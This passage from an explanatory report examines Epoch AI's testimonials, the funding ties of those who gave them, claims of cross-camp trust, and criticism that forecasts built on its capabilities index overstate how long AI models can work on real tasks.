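| Luke Muehlhauser | Coefficient Giving | Epoch's main donor | Estimating when advanced AI will arrive |
| Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | Client of Epoch | Comparing internal models |
| Rishi Bommasani | Stanford's institute for human-centred AI | Home of the AI Index, a client | Talks |
| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Open Philanthropy has funded it | Citations |
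| Tao Burga | Institute for Progress | Open Philanthropy has funded it | Citations |
| Caleb Withers | Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy has funded it | Policy reports |
| Adam Kaufman | Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy has funded it | Flashcards for learning key numbers |
| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project | Its leader advises Epoch | A forecasting model |
| Philip Fox | KIRA Center | Not among Epoch's listed donors or clients | A report on German compute strategy |
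| Abi Olvera | Golden Gate Institute for AI | Not among Epoch's listed donors or clients | Describes Epoch's reputation in Washington |

Eight of the ten people who gave testimonials work for organisations with some tie to Epoch or its main donor. The testimonials therefore come largely from the circle in which Epoch started, even though most visitors to its website must come from elsewhere. This doesn't mean that anyone praised Epoch to please a funder. Open Philanthropy paid for so much work on AI policy and safety that any group of specialists in those subjects would include many of its grantees.

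The testimonials from Epoch's survey show some of the ways people use its work, and the more specific ones are the most informative. Fox's team relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters to compare Germany's computing capacity with other countries', and said its report had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Shah wrote that DeepMind's use of the method it had developed with Epoch for combining benchmark scores "supports a wide variety of decision-making". The testimonials don't show how common any use is or how many readers were dissatisfied, because Epoch chose which answers to print and people who find its work useless are unlikely to fill in its survey.

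Neither example shows a decision that would have gone differently without Epoch. DeepMind could probably have compared its models another way, and research can inform a conversation without changing a policy. Muehlhauser's account comes closest, because he says Epoch's numbers went into an estimate that his team's grantmaking depends on.

The report for 2024 featured a different mix of admirers, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, told Epoch AI that he had several times thought he had found an error in its results, only to check its working and find that Epoch was right. This is useful evidence of quality because Epoch could have failed his checks, though Friedman was hardly a neutral judge.

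### Trust "by all camps"

Olvera told Epoch AI that it was "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Olvera said people there do not suspect Epoch of the "motivated reasoning" they see elsewhere in arguments about AI.

The range of users gives this some support. Epoch's list of notable mentions for 2025 includes a forecast from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman and may escape human control. The 2024 list includes *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, later an Epoch donor, urged the United States to stay ahead of China in building superhuman AI. The heads of Microsoft and Google have used Epoch's data to talk about an industry they want to expand. Investors such as Bridgewater pay for its advice, presumably to make money from AI, and a safety researcher at Redwood memorises its statistics.

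These people can accept Epoch's measurements without agreeing about the future. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, one reader sees a danger approaching and another sees a market for chips. Their shared trust in the measurements is valuable because arguments about policy go better when both sides start from the same facts, but people who trust Epoch's measurements don't necessarily trust its forecasts.

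"All camps" is also too broad for the evidence. None of the ten people in the 2025 report works for a trade union, a civil liberties group or a campaign against data centres. Such groups have strong opinions about AI, and Epoch's reports don't show whether they trust Epoch.

Forecasts have drawn more criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam attacked predictions that AI would soon carry out projects lasting years. For some of these predictions, forecasters convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR devised this measure and tests models on it, mostly with software tasks.

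Naam compared the results with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons calculated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's staff could count on a model for a one-hour task, the calculated horizon would be 33 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

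Naam's criticism applies mainly to how others use the index. Epoch makes the more modest claim that it summarizes benchmark results and predicts performance on other benchmarks well. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an automatic grader, while ordinary research work often has neither, so a model can improve much faster on one than on the other. The internal tasks may also be harder than METR's. Still, people use the index to forecast real work, and Lifland describes in a testimonial taking a rate of software progress from it for a new forecasting model.

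Four days earlier, Epoch had published evidence supporting Naam's side of the argument in a report on how AI models handled its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even the top two models on its index fell short of the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch would have had little reason to point this out if it wanted to protect the index's reputation.

That month Epoch also changed how it calculates the index, giving each score a better-justified range of uncertainty. It can now estimate, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues reported that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, on a scale where the record was 174. The new ranges make it easier to tell whether one model is ahead of another, but they don't measure how many hours of human work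 either can do.
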